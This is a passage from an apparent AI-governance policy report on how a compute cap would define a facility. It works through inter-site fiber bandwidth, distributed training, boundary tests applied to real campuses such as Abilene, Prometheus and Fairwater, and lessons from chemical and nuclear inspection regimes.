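3. The sites exchange their results, average them and make the same adjustments to both copies.

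Each site therefore sends one number per parameter at every exchange:

traffic = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ seconds between exchanges

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and the sites exchange a 16-bit result for each parameter every 10 seconds. Each site then sends 10¹² × 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 × 10¹² bits per second, or 1.6 Tbit/s. This is 16 times the 2023 executive order's threshold of 100 Gbit/s and 64 times the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s.

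The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The link is always busy.** If the chips instead stop working during each exchange, and the company allows half a second for it, the link has to carry 32 Tbit/s.
- **There are only two sites.** For *n* sites in a ring, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, multiply the traffic by 2(*n* − 1)/*n*. Eight sites would each send 2.8 Tbit/s.
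- **The model is very large.** A model with 60 billion parameters would need only 96 Gbit/s, just under the executive order's threshold.
- **The sites send every number in full.** Compression would reduce the traffic, while error correction and other overhead would add to it.

Long-distance fiber can easily carry 1.6 Tbit/s. Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibers has 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each, so two channels would be enough. The company may not need to lay new cable. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a governance paper, points to the vast amount of unused cable, or "dark fibre", in the United States.

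Epoch AI also worked through a much larger case, a 10 GW training run for a model with 72 trillion parameters. The run would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber with 6,000 Tbit/s between neighboring sites. Each exchange between the sites would take about 0.22 seconds, and together the exchanges would lengthen training by at most 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

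Epoch chose places with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare power. Every site would therefore comply with a 1 GW cap that counted distant sites separately, even though the training run would use ten times the limit.

Epoch still expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get the power, but a cap would take that option away for the largest projects. If the law ignored fiber links between sites, a company could split a project across several and avoid the cap for a small fraction of what it was already spending.

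Companies have already tried training across sites. Epoch reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested splitting training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes a group of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles apart and another about 50 miles away, where Google was upgrading the fiber.

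### What if the sites exchange data less often?

Some training methods let each site work alone for many steps before combining results. If the two sites exchange data a hundredth as often, once every 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), the average traffic falls from 1.6 Tbit/s to 16 Gbit/s. Rounding each exchanged number to fewer bits reduces the traffic further.

| Time between exchanges | Bits per parameter | Average traffic | Compared with 100 Gbit/s | Compared with 25 Gbit/s |
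|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 16 | 1,600 Gbit/s | Over | Over |
| 100 seconds | 16 | 160 Gbit/s | Over | Over |
| 1,000 seconds | 16 | 16 Gbit/s | Under | Under |
| 1,000 seconds | 4 | 4 Gbit/s | Under | Under |

A link of exactly 25 Gbit/s would send the 16 Tbit in each full exchange in 640 seconds, before the next exchange was due, and the chips could keep working during the transfer. So two sites could train a trillion-parameter model together without exceeding either threshold. A rule based only on bandwidth would not group them. The draft treaty still would, because it has a separate condition for chips that work on the same job.

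These methods can make the model worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that going from one group of chips to eight lowers quality as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. On that estimate, eight sites with 100,000 H100e each would do about as well as one site with 530,000. That is a large loss, but the company would still have more than five times the effective capacity that a cap of 100,000 H100e was meant to allow.

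Results from 2026 suggest that the loss can be smaller. Douillard and colleagues at Google trained models of up to 9 billion parameters with the chips in eight loosely connected groups. The largest model averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks and 55.3% on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% when trained in the standard way. Rounding the numbers exchanged between groups to 4 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 2 bits badly damaged the model.

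*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also tried this over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than with standard methods over the same network, though Google had not reserved the extra bandwidth that standard training would normally get.

A trillion-parameter model is about 80 times larger than that one, so these experiments don't show what the loss would be at the largest scale. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compared better with standard training as models grew. A drafter should assume that training over slow links is possible with some loss of quality, and that this loss is likely to shrink.

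Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, can need even less communication. One site can generate the attempts while another uses them to update the model, and Epoch AI notes that the first site can work with a slightly outdated copy. Sending that site a new copy of a trillion-parameter model every hour would take an average of 4.4 Gbit/s. The attempts it sends back are mostly text, which is much smaller.

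### Prometheus, spread across a business park

Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, consists of ordinary data center buildings, weatherproof tents and halls that belong to other companies. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* lists 27 buildings along the full length of the business park, including one that QTS owns and three that Vantage developed. Epoch projected 676 MW of IT power from 30 November 2026, when two new gas plants were due to be fully running, and 1,022 MW in 2028.

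Each gas plant powers its own group of tents. The plants are about 4.5 miles (7 km) apart, according to measuredai's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, so the two groups of tents are probably about that far apart too. Amazon and Microsoft have sites in the same park, and Google has a campus directly across the road from Meta's. Rivals' data centers therefore sit between parts of Prometheus, and only ownership and the network show which halls belong together.

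Meta calls Prometheus a single cluster. Each building has its own network, and a further layer of switches connects these networks. One diagram in Meta's post shows five buildings connected this way. The same kind of switches can connect Meta's regions, with 16,000 to 48,000 Tbit/s between each pair. Even 16,000 Tbit/s is 10,000 times the traffic in the two-site example, and would let 20,000 GPUs send data at 800 Gbit/s at once.

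How much of Prometheus trains together is less certain. Meta's post refers to "tens of thousands of GPUs", but Epoch's estimate of 770,000 H100e implies many more unless each chip is equivalent to about eight H100s. Some halls may have joined the network later or do other work. measuredai reports that Meta trains its Muse models at Prometheus and is extending its scheduling software to run training jobs across separate buildings. The New Albany campus also supports Instagram, WhatsApp and advertising.

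Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that Meta intends to build AI clusters across regions hundreds of kilometers apart.

### Fairwater's 700-mile link

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites are a clearer test of whether fiber should matter, because no distance rule would group Wisconsin with Georgia. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the Wisconsin site has 369 MW of IT power and 446,000 H100e. Adding the Atlanta site's 636 MW and 769,000 H100e brings the total to 1,005 MW and 1.2 million H100e. A cap of one million H100e would therefore allow the two sites if they were counted separately, but not if they were counted as one facility.

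Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that a dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), links the two sites directly and will eventually reach others. Microsoft laid some of the fiber for this purpose and reused cables it had acquired years earlier. The network doesn't carry general cloud traffic, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

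Microsoft has announced 120,000 miles of fiber but has not announced the bandwidth of the link between the two sites. The mileage is a poor measure of capacity or distance because the industry usually counts each strand in a cable separately, so 100 miles of cable with 200 strands would be 20,000 fiber miles. Capacity also depends on the equipment at each end.

Microsoft clearly designed the sites to train together. One of its managers described "a network of sites supporting that one job", and the company expects the sites to cooperate on training in nearly real time. These statements date from November 2025, before the Wisconsin site began operating, which Epoch dates to April 2026. w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports that Microsoft called the site fully operational in June. The announcements therefore describe the link's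 intended use, and neither names a model that the two sites have trained together.

Microsoft lists OpenAI, its own superintelligence team and its Copilot products among the users of the network, which can run different jobs at different sites. The two sites might train a single model one day and work for separate customers the next.

### Three rules for a fiber link

A cap could treat two distant sites as one facility if any of these is true:

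- **Installed bandwidth:** the link between them can carry more than a set amount, such as 100 Gbit/s.
- **Dedicated link:** their owner or user controls a link reserved for traffic between its AI sites.
- **Joint use:** the sites work on the same training job.

The rules disagree about several realistic cases.

| Case | Installed bandwidth | Dedicated link | Joint use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites train one model in step over their own fiber | One facility | One facility | One facility |
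| They do the same over 2 Tbit/s rented on a telecom company's shared network | One facility | Separate | One facility |
| They exchange results every 17 minutes over a rented 25 Gbit/s link | Separate | Separate | One facility |
| They have a fast link of their own but only use it for backups | One facility | One facility | Separate |
| Two ordinary cloud data centers share a fast general network | One facility | Separate | Separate |

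### Installed bandwidth and ordinary cloud regions

Bandwidth is the easiest of the three to measure. An inspector at either end can count the ports and optical equipment on the outgoing lines, then compare them with the company's network plans. The count goes out of date quickly, though, because a company can increase a cable's capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends. Inspectors would have to return often or seal the unused fibers.

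The larger problem is that a bandwidth threshold low enough to catch slow training also catches routine cloud traffic. Cloud companies copy customers' data between groups of data centers, called regions, so that one region can take over if another fails. Copying one petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day takes an average of 93 Gbit/s, almost six times the 16 Gbit/s needed to train a trillion-parameter model when sites exchange data every 17 minutes.

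Suppose a cloud company has three data centers in one metropolitan area, each with 40,000 H100e that it rents to thousands of customers. Links of 400 Gbit/s join the sites, but no job uses more than one of them. Under a bandwidth threshold of 100 Gbit/s, the three sites count as one facility with 120,000 H100e, over a cap of 100,000. measuredai reports that Google's cloud region in Columbus has three zones, so the layout is realistic.

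If the rule also counted indirect connections, as the executive order did, it could treat all of a cloud company's regions as one facility.

To exclude ordinary traffic, drafters could count only links between the special networks that connect GPUs. That rule would cover Meta's design, but it would miss Google's very large training runs across sites, which measuredai reports use the company's general data center network. It would also miss the method that Douillard and colleagues tested, which sends its updates over the general network through ordinary processors.

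A high threshold, such as 1 Tbit/s, would have fewer side effects because it would exclude the three cloud data centers, and it would still cover two sites training a trillion-parameter model in step. A company could stay below the threshold by exchanging data less often, but would probably get a somewhat worse model for the same amount of computing.

### Who controls the link?

A dedicated link is better evidence of a company's plans than bandwidth alone, because the company has chosen to reserve it for AI. It also leaves a paper trail of construction permits, leases and purchase contracts. A new underground route from Wisconsin to Atlanta would cost about $60 million, at the roughly $53,000 per kilometer Epoch AI assumes for laying fiber. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the analyst Dylan Patel puts Microsoft's contracts with fiber companies at more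 than $10 billion.

This rule would exempt most cloud regions, since their links carry all kinds of traffic. But a company could easily avoid it by letting some email and backups onto its AI network and arguing that the network was no longer dedicated. It could also rent capacity from a telecom company, since two channels on that company's fiber would carry the whole 1.6 Tbit/s.

The rule could be very strict for companies that kept a dedicated network. Microsoft's network connects the Fairwater sites to older supercomputers, and Microsoft will add more sites as it builds them. If the network made all of these sites one facility, they would have to share a single site's allowance. The per-site cap would work much like a limit on the whole company, even if each site always trained its own models.

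### Did the sites train together?

Of the three rules, only joint use directly matches a cap meant to limit training runs. Under this rule, the cable's owner and speed don't matter. But a company can start a joint job across sites by changing its software, so a regulator can't settle the boundary before construction or by looking at the buildings.

The best evidence would be the records of the scheduling software, which assigns jobs to chips. An inspector could compare them with data from two kinds of meters:

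- **Network meters** show how much data passes between the sites and when. Training in step should produce a regular pattern in both directions. Meta encrypts its links between regions, so a meter on the cable would show the amount and timing of the traffic but not its content.
- **Power meters** might show the two sites speeding up and slowing down together. Large training jobs make a data center's power use rise and fall, but Microsoft smooths out these swings with extra computing work and energy storage.

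Both patterns would be much weaker if the sites exchanged results only every 17 minutes. Each exchange involves only 2 terabytes of data, so a company could also disguise it as a backup. An inspector might need to see what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues expect that reliable checks on chip use would initially require continuing physical access to the chips, which is far more intrusive than counting cables.

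### Registering links and limiting joint jobs

A cap meant to keep each site small enough to inspect doesn't need to account for fiber links, because inspectors have to visit sites in Wisconsin and Georgia separately even if fiber connects them.

For a cap on training runs, a regulator could use bandwidth to decide which companies must keep records, and joint use of sites to decide whether they have broken the limit. Any company with two large AI sites and a link above 25 Gbit/s between them would register the link and keep its scheduling and traffic records for inspectors. Many cloud companies would have to register, but they would face only extra paperwork, not a loss of capacity. Large sites with slower links would also need occasional checks, since reinforcement learning can run over a few gigabits per second.

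The limit would then apply to the chips working on one job, wherever they are. Under a limit of one million H100e, Microsoft could use all 1.2 million H100e at its two Fairwater sites for separate jobs. If it trained one model across both sites, it would have to leave about 215,000 H100e out of that job. Inspectors would check the records from both sites to confirm this.

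## How do treaty and safety inspectors define a site?

Inspectors checking for a joint training job would have to visit each site and know which buildings they could enter. Chemical and nuclear inspectors already have rules for this. Those rules distinguish between what an operator must declare, what inspectors may see, and what counts toward a limit. A compute cap could set a different boundary for each.

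### Three levels at a chemical factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into ordinary chemical factories to check that nobody is making them. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines an industrial facility at three levels, each inside the next. The duties in the table come from the full treaty text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

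| Level | What it includes | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical | No declaration of its own |
| Plant | A "relatively self-contained area, structure or building" with one or more units, and the stores and small offices that serve it | Details of its location and activities; the main focus of an inspection |
| Plant site | The "local integration of one or more plants" under "one operational control", plus common infrastructure such as utilities, laboratories and warehouses | The declaration itself; a limit on routine inspections, usually two a year |

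The levels let inspectors look closely at one building without opening a whole complex to them. According to US guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), inspectors have "unimpeded" access to the whole of most declared plants. Elsewhere on the plant site, they need a specific question to resolve, and the company can restrict what they see. A company that wrongly lists a shared warehouse as part of a plant therefore exposes the warehouse to a more intrusive inspection.

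The choice of level also affects thresholds. A country must list a site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of certain organic chemicals in total. It must also list a site with "one or more plants" that made more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons.

If the 30-tonne threshold applies to each plant separately, as the wording suggests, a site that makes 160 tonnes of a phosphorus chemical in one plant has to be listed, but a site that makes the same amount in eight plants of 20 tonnes each does not. A compute limit on each hall would have the same weakness.

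### The fence line or the organization chart?

The convention doesn't define "operational control". The Bureau of Industry and Security suggests that the operator is whoever is responsible for the plants' budget, profits, production planning and decisions. To find the operator, it suggests that a company start with the plant it has to declare and go up its organization chart until it reaches whoever has those responsibilities. The plant site includes every plant that operator controls in the same place, even those that handle no declared chemicals, and the common infrastructure that supports them, whoever controls it.

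A plant site can be much smaller than the fenced area. A complex with four independent business groups can have four plant sites. A tenant that deals with its neighbors only through contracts is a separate site, even if one company owns them all. A plant across town is also separate, even if it receives chemicals by truck from a plant in the complex.

OPCW inspectors disagreed about this approach. U.S. Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2003), a diplomatic cable, reports on a meeting where a US official presented the approach to most of the OPCW's inspection team leaders. Some of them supported it, while others thought the boundary should always start from the fence line, regardless of ownership or control. The cable attributes many past difficulties during US inspections to this issue. It gives only the American side, but the disagreement is easy to understand, since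 inspectors can see a fence but have to rely on a company to tell them how it is organized.

More recent US advice gives the fence more weight. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* says the fence or property line is the typical boundary. A company with independent business units can still draw its boundary by operational control, but it has to support that boundary with official documents.

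The 2006 guidance also warns companies not to define their sites too narrowly. A company would find it hard to justify 20 plant sites on a complex with four business groups, and it could face 20 separate inspections instead of four. Companies therefore have some reason not to split a site.

Under a compute cap, companies would have a strong reason to divide their sites into more facilities. If the cap were 100,000 H100e per facility, four facilities could hold 400,000 H100e and 20 could hold 2 million. Most companies would accept 16 more inspections to gain 1.6 million H100e. They could also create new business groups without moving any chips, so operational control is a poor basis for site boundaries under a cap unless the law also groups affiliates.

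### A capacity limit on one facility

The convention has something close to a per-site cap for the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents. A country may make them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and generally must do so at a "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 liters, and the vessels larger than 5 liters may hold at most 500 liters in total.

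This rule limits equipment as well as output, much as a compute cap might limit installed chips. But vessels of 5 liters or less don't count toward the total, so a facility could add another 500 liters in 5-liter vessels without exceeding the limit.

Other limits make the gap less important. No country may have more than one tonne of these chemicals at a time for all permitted purposes, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The convention allows some production elsewhere, but no more than 10 kg a year at each additional facility. A country therefore gains very little by splitting its production. A per-site compute cap alone would not limit a country's total compute in this way.

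### Countries draw their own nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, defines a "facility" as a reactor, an enrichment plant or one of several other listed types of plant. Any other location also counts if it customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. An effective kilogram adjusts the weight of uranium for its enrichment, somewhat as an H100-equivalent adjusts the number of chips for their speed.

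The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA broader access in countries that accept it, adds the wider term "site". A site is the area the country marks out around a facility, and it must include all co-located installations that provide or use "essential services", such as waste treatment. The aim is to make sure nobody is using a declared facility's staff, equipment and services for secret nuclear work next door.

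Ownership does not affect what counts as part of a site. The IAEA's guidelines give computing services as an example of an essential service, so a computing center next to a nuclear site could count as part of that site. A site is usually one continuous area but can have two or more separate parts.

The country has to provide a map and describe every building on the site. The IAEA's sample declaration, for an invented country called Ruritania, includes a cafeteria and a visitor center. The IAEA recommends that the country explain any boundary that looks odd, for example because it seems to bend around one building.

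One such case is Ruritania's research center, which once included three buildings where scientists studied low-grade uranium ore. The work stopped, the government sold the buildings to private companies, and the new map leaves them out. According to an attachment that gives this history, the owners are willing to meet the IAEA, though their research is highly proprietary. The end of the uranium work is a better reason to exclude the buildings than the sale, which should not be enough on its own because ownership is not a factor.

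Later IAEA guidance encourages countries to consult the agency when they are unsure about a boundary. The IAEA can also ask about a place outside the site that it thinks may be "functionally related" to the site's work. The country must then make "every reasonable effort" to describe the activities at that place and identify who carries them out. The IAEA can therefore investigate a building without first establishing whether it is part of the site.

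### Who wins a dispute over the perimeter?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more formal procedure for a "challenge inspection", which one country can request if it suspects another of breaking the treaty. The OPCW text sets out these steps for a site that the inspected country hasn't declared:

1. The requesting country draws a perimeter at least 10 meters outside any building, without cutting through existing security fences.
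2. If the inspected country objects, it has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to propose an alternative. Its perimeter must contain the whole requested area and should normally stay close to the original line.
3. The inspectors and the inspected country negotiate. If they still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the location, the inspected country's perimeter becomes final.

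If the two sides can't agree on a boundary, the inspected country's version is used. That version can only make the area larger, so it can't leave out a building that the other country named. The inspected country might still benefit from a larger area, since the inspectors would have more ground to cover.

A compute cap could use a similar procedure, in which the company submits a map and the regulator can challenge it. The company would want a smaller area, though, because fewer chips would count toward the cap. The law should therefore use the larger of the two proposed boundaries until the dispute ends.

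Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100e and a company's map shows two halls that together hold 80,000. The regulator thinks a third hall, with 40,000, belongs to the same site. If the company's map applied during the dispute, all three halls could run and the company would gain from every delay. If the regulator's map applied, the company would have to leave 20,000 H100e idle and would want a quick decision, so the regulator would need a deadline too.

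### Two European definitions

The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive regulates pollution from large industrial plants. It defines its basic unit, the "installation", as a technical unit that carries out a regulated activity, plus any directly associated activities on the same site that have a technical connection to it. A fuel store that feeds a furnace by conveyor belt would probably count as part of the furnace's installation.

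Applied to data centers, this definition could group two halls that depend on one cooling plant. It would not group halls in different cities, even if fiber counted as a technical connection, because the halls must be on the same site. That requirement prevents cables from joining all of a country's data centers into one group, but someone still has to decide what "the same site" means.

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, aims to prevent major chemical accidents. Its main unit is the "establishment", defined as "the whole location under the control of an operator" where dangerous substances are present, including shared infrastructure. In this directive, an installation is a smaller technical unit inside the establishment. The operator adds up the substances across all installations in the establishment, and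 larger totals bring stricter duties.

Seveso III counts the "actual or anticipated presence" of a substance, so an operator can't escape its duties just because a tank is empty during an inspection. A compute cap could similarly count chips that a company has ordered for a hall, which would give the regulator time to object before the chips arrived.

The difficult case is two neighboring operators. If the threshold for a substance is 100 tonnes and each operator holds 60, neither location reaches it, although a fire could spread through all 120 tonnes. If one operator ran all the same tanks, they would count as a single establishment and exceed the threshold.

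### Neighbors share information but stay separate

Seveso III deals with part of this problem through what it calls "domino effects", in which an accident at one establishment makes an accident at another more likely or more severe. It sets no fixed distance for this. National authorities have to identify establishments where location and the substances present create such a risk. The operators must then:

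- exchange enough information for each to include the combined hazard in its safety and emergency plans, and
- cooperate in informing the public and nearby sites that the directive doesn't cover.

The European Union also requires an operator with large quantities to write a safety report that identifies neighboring establishments that could increase the danger. But the authorities don't add the neighbors' quantities together, and neither operator becomes responsible for the other's tanks.

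These duties apply only to locations that already qualify as establishments, so the two operators with 60 tonnes each would not have to exchange information. Neighbor duties under a compute cap would need a much lower threshold than the cap, perhaps a tenth of it. Otherwise, a company could split a project among several small owners, and none of them would have to report anything.

Operators of neighboring data halls could report the power plants, cables and customers they share. They should report to the regulator, not to each other, because they may be rivals. In the earlier example of three investment funds that rent their halls to one AI developer, the regulator would see that all three have the same tenant.

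At Abilene, Oracle and Microsoft would each have to disclose links to the other's campus, but each would keep its own compute allowance unless those disclosures revealed a reason to group the two campuses.

### Separate duties for halls, campuses and linked sites

Drafters could combine these ideas by giving each level its own duty, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does:

| Level | Duty |
|---|---|
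| Hall | A list of chips, a power meter and access for inspectors |
| Campus | A declared map, and the cap on total capacity |
| Linked sites | Records of data traffic and joint training jobs |

The law would have to specify that the cap applies to the campus, or companies would argue that each hall was a separate facility. The map should show nearby buildings that the company has excluded, with the reasons, as Ruritania's declaration does. Inspectors could then concentrate on the halls with AI chips and ask about an excluded building only if something suggested it was connected to those halls.

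### Chips can leave on a truck

Nuclear and chemical inspectors can usually assume that the main equipment will still be there when they return. Chips are much easier to move. A 72-chip rack like Oracle's at Abilene has roughly 180 H100e, so a company 20,000 H100e over a cap could comply on the day of an inspection by removing about 110 racks. To keep using the racks, it would need another hall with more than 11 MW of spare power and suitable cooling, which would be harder to hide than the racks.

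Annual maps would be too slow to track such moves. Countries update their nuclear site maps by 15 May for the previous calendar year, so a change in early January can go unreported for about 16 months. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for some industrial chemicals are a better model. If a company plans additional activity after its country has filed the annual declaration, the country must declare that activity at least five days before it begins. A compute regulator could require similar notice before a company moved a large number of chips, and could check their serial numbers at the origin and destination.

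Moving a rack also leaves less evidence than handling nuclear material does. The IAEA can take environmental samples in any building on a site, and these may reveal that someone handled nuclear material there years earlier. An empty data hall still has its power lines and cooling pipes, but they don't show which model the chips trained. To find that out, inspectors would need records that the company couldn't alter.

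The biggest difference is that chips can work together without being near each other. Under the US guidance, two chemical plants on opposite sides of town are separate sites even if one supplies the other, and each delivery still has to go by truck. Two data halls linked by fiber could start a joint training job hours after an inspector had approved both site maps. A right like the IAEA's to ask about functionally related places would be useful, because a regulator could demand the scheduling records of a hall hundreds of kilometers away without redrawing either campus's boundary.

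## What would each boundary test say about today's campuses?

The table below applies nine boundary tests to four real projects. Each cell gives the number of facilities, then the IT power of the largest one. A question mark means public evidence isn't enough to determine the answer.

The counts cover the AI halls that Epoch AI believes are running, plus Microsoft's two unfinished halls at Abilene. "Owner" means the owner of the chips, including its affiliates. The last three tests have no distance limit, so they could also cover halls elsewhere, but the table counts only the halls in each column. For Colossus 2, the table uses the 946 MW figure from Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November. Epoch's later estimate of 1,246 MW would add 300 MW to every Memphis figure except the one for a single building.

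| Test | Abilene | Memphis | Prometheus | Fairwater pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single building | 10; 336 MW | 3 or more; about 490 MW? | 18; 76 MW? | 5; 369 MW |
| Touching properties, any owner | 1; 1,496 MW? | 2 or more; up to 946 MW? | ? | 2; 636 MW |
| Within a quarter mile, any owner | 1; 1,496 MW | 2 or more; up to 946 MW? | ? | 2; 636 MW |
| Within one mile, same owner | 2; 824 MW | 2; 946 MW | 1 or more; up to 676 MW? | 2; 636 MW |
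| Within ten miles, same owner | 2; 824 MW | 1; 1,286 MW | 1; 676 MW | 2; 636 MW |
| Epoch AI's definition (about 10 km) | 1 or 2; 1,496 or 824 MW? | 2; 946 MW | 1; 676 MW | 2; 636 MW |
| Common hardware owner | 2; 824 MW | 1; 1,286 MW | 1; 676 MW | 1; 1,005 MW |
| Common user | 2; 824 MW? | Up to 1,286 MW? | 1; 676 MW | Up to 1,005 MW? |
| Network link | 1 or more; up to 1,496 MW? | 1 or more; up to 1,286 MW? | 1; 676 MW? | 1; 1,005 MW |

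### Why some cells have question marks

The capacity of each building in Memphis is unclear, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives totals for the whole site. The 490 MW figure for the largest building is the site's total in April 2026, when builders had only just started on the second building's main cooling equipment.

The Southaven building that xAI announced as its third data center adds to the doubt. According to Baxtel's directory page *xAI*, it is now running, and SpaceX's prospectus lists it as part of the Colossus 2 cluster. Epoch took some of its chip counts from that prospectus, so its total may already include the building. Converge Digest quotes Musk as counting the building in "our Colossus training compute", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that xAI's halls share a network.

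At Prometheus, the main unknowns are the property lines and the distances between halls. A distance test that ignored ownership could also count Google's halls across the road as part of the site. A regulator could settle these questions with land records and a survey.

Finding out who uses the chips is harder. Epoch AI notes that deals between AI companies and cloud companies are often secret. It lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as likely users of the Fairwater sites, and it names three users of Colossus 2 without giving their shares.

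### Where the tests disagree

Depending on the boundary test, the largest facility is 336 to 1,496 MW at Abilene, about 490 to 1,286 MW in Memphis, 369 to 1,005 MW at Fairwater and, counting only Meta's chips, about 76 to 676 MW at Prometheus. The choice of test affects the outcome only if the cap falls within a project's range. A cap of 1 GW of IT power falls within the first three ranges, but Meta could run all of Prometheus under it today.

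The tests differ most clearly on Fairwater. It counts as two facilities under every distance test, because its sites are in different states. Under the owner and network tests, it counts as one facility of 1,005 MW. That exceeds a 1 GW cap by only 0.5%, a margin far smaller than the usual error in Epoch's estimates.

Baxtel puts the main Colossus 2 building in Memphis 8.12 miles (13.1 km) from Colossus 1. That is within a ten-mile limit but outside Epoch's 10 km limit, so the choice between them changes the site's total by 340 MW.

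Baxtel puts the Southaven building 0.38 miles from the main Colossus 2 building. If that is the distance between their centers, a quarter-mile test that measures between centers would count them as separate sites. Cleanview gives their floor areas as about 1 million and 810,000 square feet. If both buildings are also square and have one story, their nearest walls are about 0.2 miles apart, so a quarter-mile test that measures between walls would count them as one site.

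At Abilene, the result also depends on how distance is measured. In Epoch coordinates republished by Globaia (2026), the Oracle and Microsoft campuses are about 140 meters apart at their nearest edges but 1.1 km apart at their centers. The table uses the distance between edges. If distance were measured between centers, as EPA does for oil and gas sites, the ten buildings would be two facilities.

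Treating each building as a separate site favors campuses made up of small buildings. Each of Meta's tents at Prometheus has about 26 MW of IT power, while Microsoft's first building in Wisconsin has 369 MW. A cap of 100 MW per building would apparently allow every hall at Prometheus, no matter how many tents Meta added, but none at Abilene, where Oracle's halls have 103 MW each.

Without a distance limit, the owner and user tests can also combine projects from different columns. Microsoft owns the chips at both Fairwater sites and will own those in its Abilene halls, so an owner test would count both sites and those halls as one 1,677 MW facility across three states. A user test could combine even more, since Epoch AI reports that all seven US Stargate sites will serve OpenAI, with more than 9 GW of facility power planned by 2029. A per-site cap with either test would in practice be a per-company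 cap.

Construction will change which disagreements between the tests matter. Epoch AI expects the Wisconsin site to grow from one building to eleven by mid-2028, with 2,263 MW. It would then exceed a 1 GW cap whether or not the law counted Atlanta with it. Prometheus is due to reach 1,022 MW in July 2028, so the boundary will start to matter there.

### Which test suits which purpose?

A limit on the largest training run needs a test based on the network. Under a cap of one million H100e, distance tests would let Microsoft train one model on 1.2 million across its two Fairwater sites. A network test would count those sites together, and it would count Oracle's and Microsoft's halls at Abilene separately if no fast link joins them. But a link shows only that two sites could be used for the same training run, so the regulator would still need their job records to tell whether they were.

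A limit on one actor needs an ownership test, and that test should give more weight to who uses the chips than to who owns them. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle and SpaceXAI's chips at both Memphis sites. Under a test based on hardware ownership, none of that capacity would count as Anthropic's.

If the cap is meant to keep each inspection manageable, distance is the natural test. Inspectors can easily visit both Oracle's and Microsoft's halls at Abilene in one trip, so the cap should count them together despite their different owners. A network test could force Microsoft to shut down capacity at Fairwater without making either site easier to inspect.

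The tests also differ in how much work they take and how companies could get around them:

| Test | Cost to apply | Can a company predict the result? | How inspectors would check | How a company could split a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single building | Low | Yes | Look at the buildings | Use more, smaller buildings |
| Touching properties | Low | Yes, until land changes hands | Land records | Sell a strip of land |
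| Fixed distance | Low | Yes | A survey | Widen the gaps |
| Hardware owner | Medium | Mostly | Purchase and company records | Have unrelated funds buy the chips |
| User | High | Only if it knows its customers' other contracts | Contracts at every level of renting | Spread use over several contracts or companies |
| Network link | High | Yes for cables, less so for joint jobs | Network plans, job records and visits | Use slower links and exchange data less often |

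A company can easily get around the cheapest tests by moving walls or property lines, but it has to do this before it builds, or else buy and sell land afterwards. User and network tests more closely track how the chips are used, but a company can change the result in a day by signing a contract or changing its software.

### A rule with a contestable middle

A combined rule can settle the clear cases by distance and require hard-to-gather evidence only for the doubtful ones. One version would adapt FERC's distance bands for power plants and apply them to halls where one company, together with its affiliates, owns the chips or has the right to use most of the capacity.

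- **Less than one mile apart:** the halls are always one facility.
- **One to ten miles apart:** the halls are one facility unless the company proves that they operate separately.
- **Ten miles or more apart:** the halls are always separate.

At Abilene, Oracle and Microsoft would have separate facilities, because they own different chips and apparently serve different users. In Memphis, Colossus 1 would fall in the middle zone. SpaceXAI could argue that Colossus 1 is separate because Anthropic uses all of it, but Anthropic also uses part of Colossus 2, which weakens the argument. Meta would struggle to split Prometheus after calling it a single cluster. The two Fairwater sites would be separate.

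The middle zone removes most of the benefit of widening a gap slightly. With a single line at one mile, a company could get a second allowance by building a second hall 1.1 miles from the first instead of 0.9. Under the combined rule, the two halls would still count together unless the company proved they were separate.

The rule still has a sharp line at ten miles, and one project is already beyond it. The Stargate site in Shackelford County is about 13 miles from Oracle's Abilene campus, and the two have the same chip owner and user. The rule would treat them as two facilities, with a combined 2,224 MW when both are complete. An outer limit of 15 miles would put them in the middle zone, but companies could then build just beyond that.

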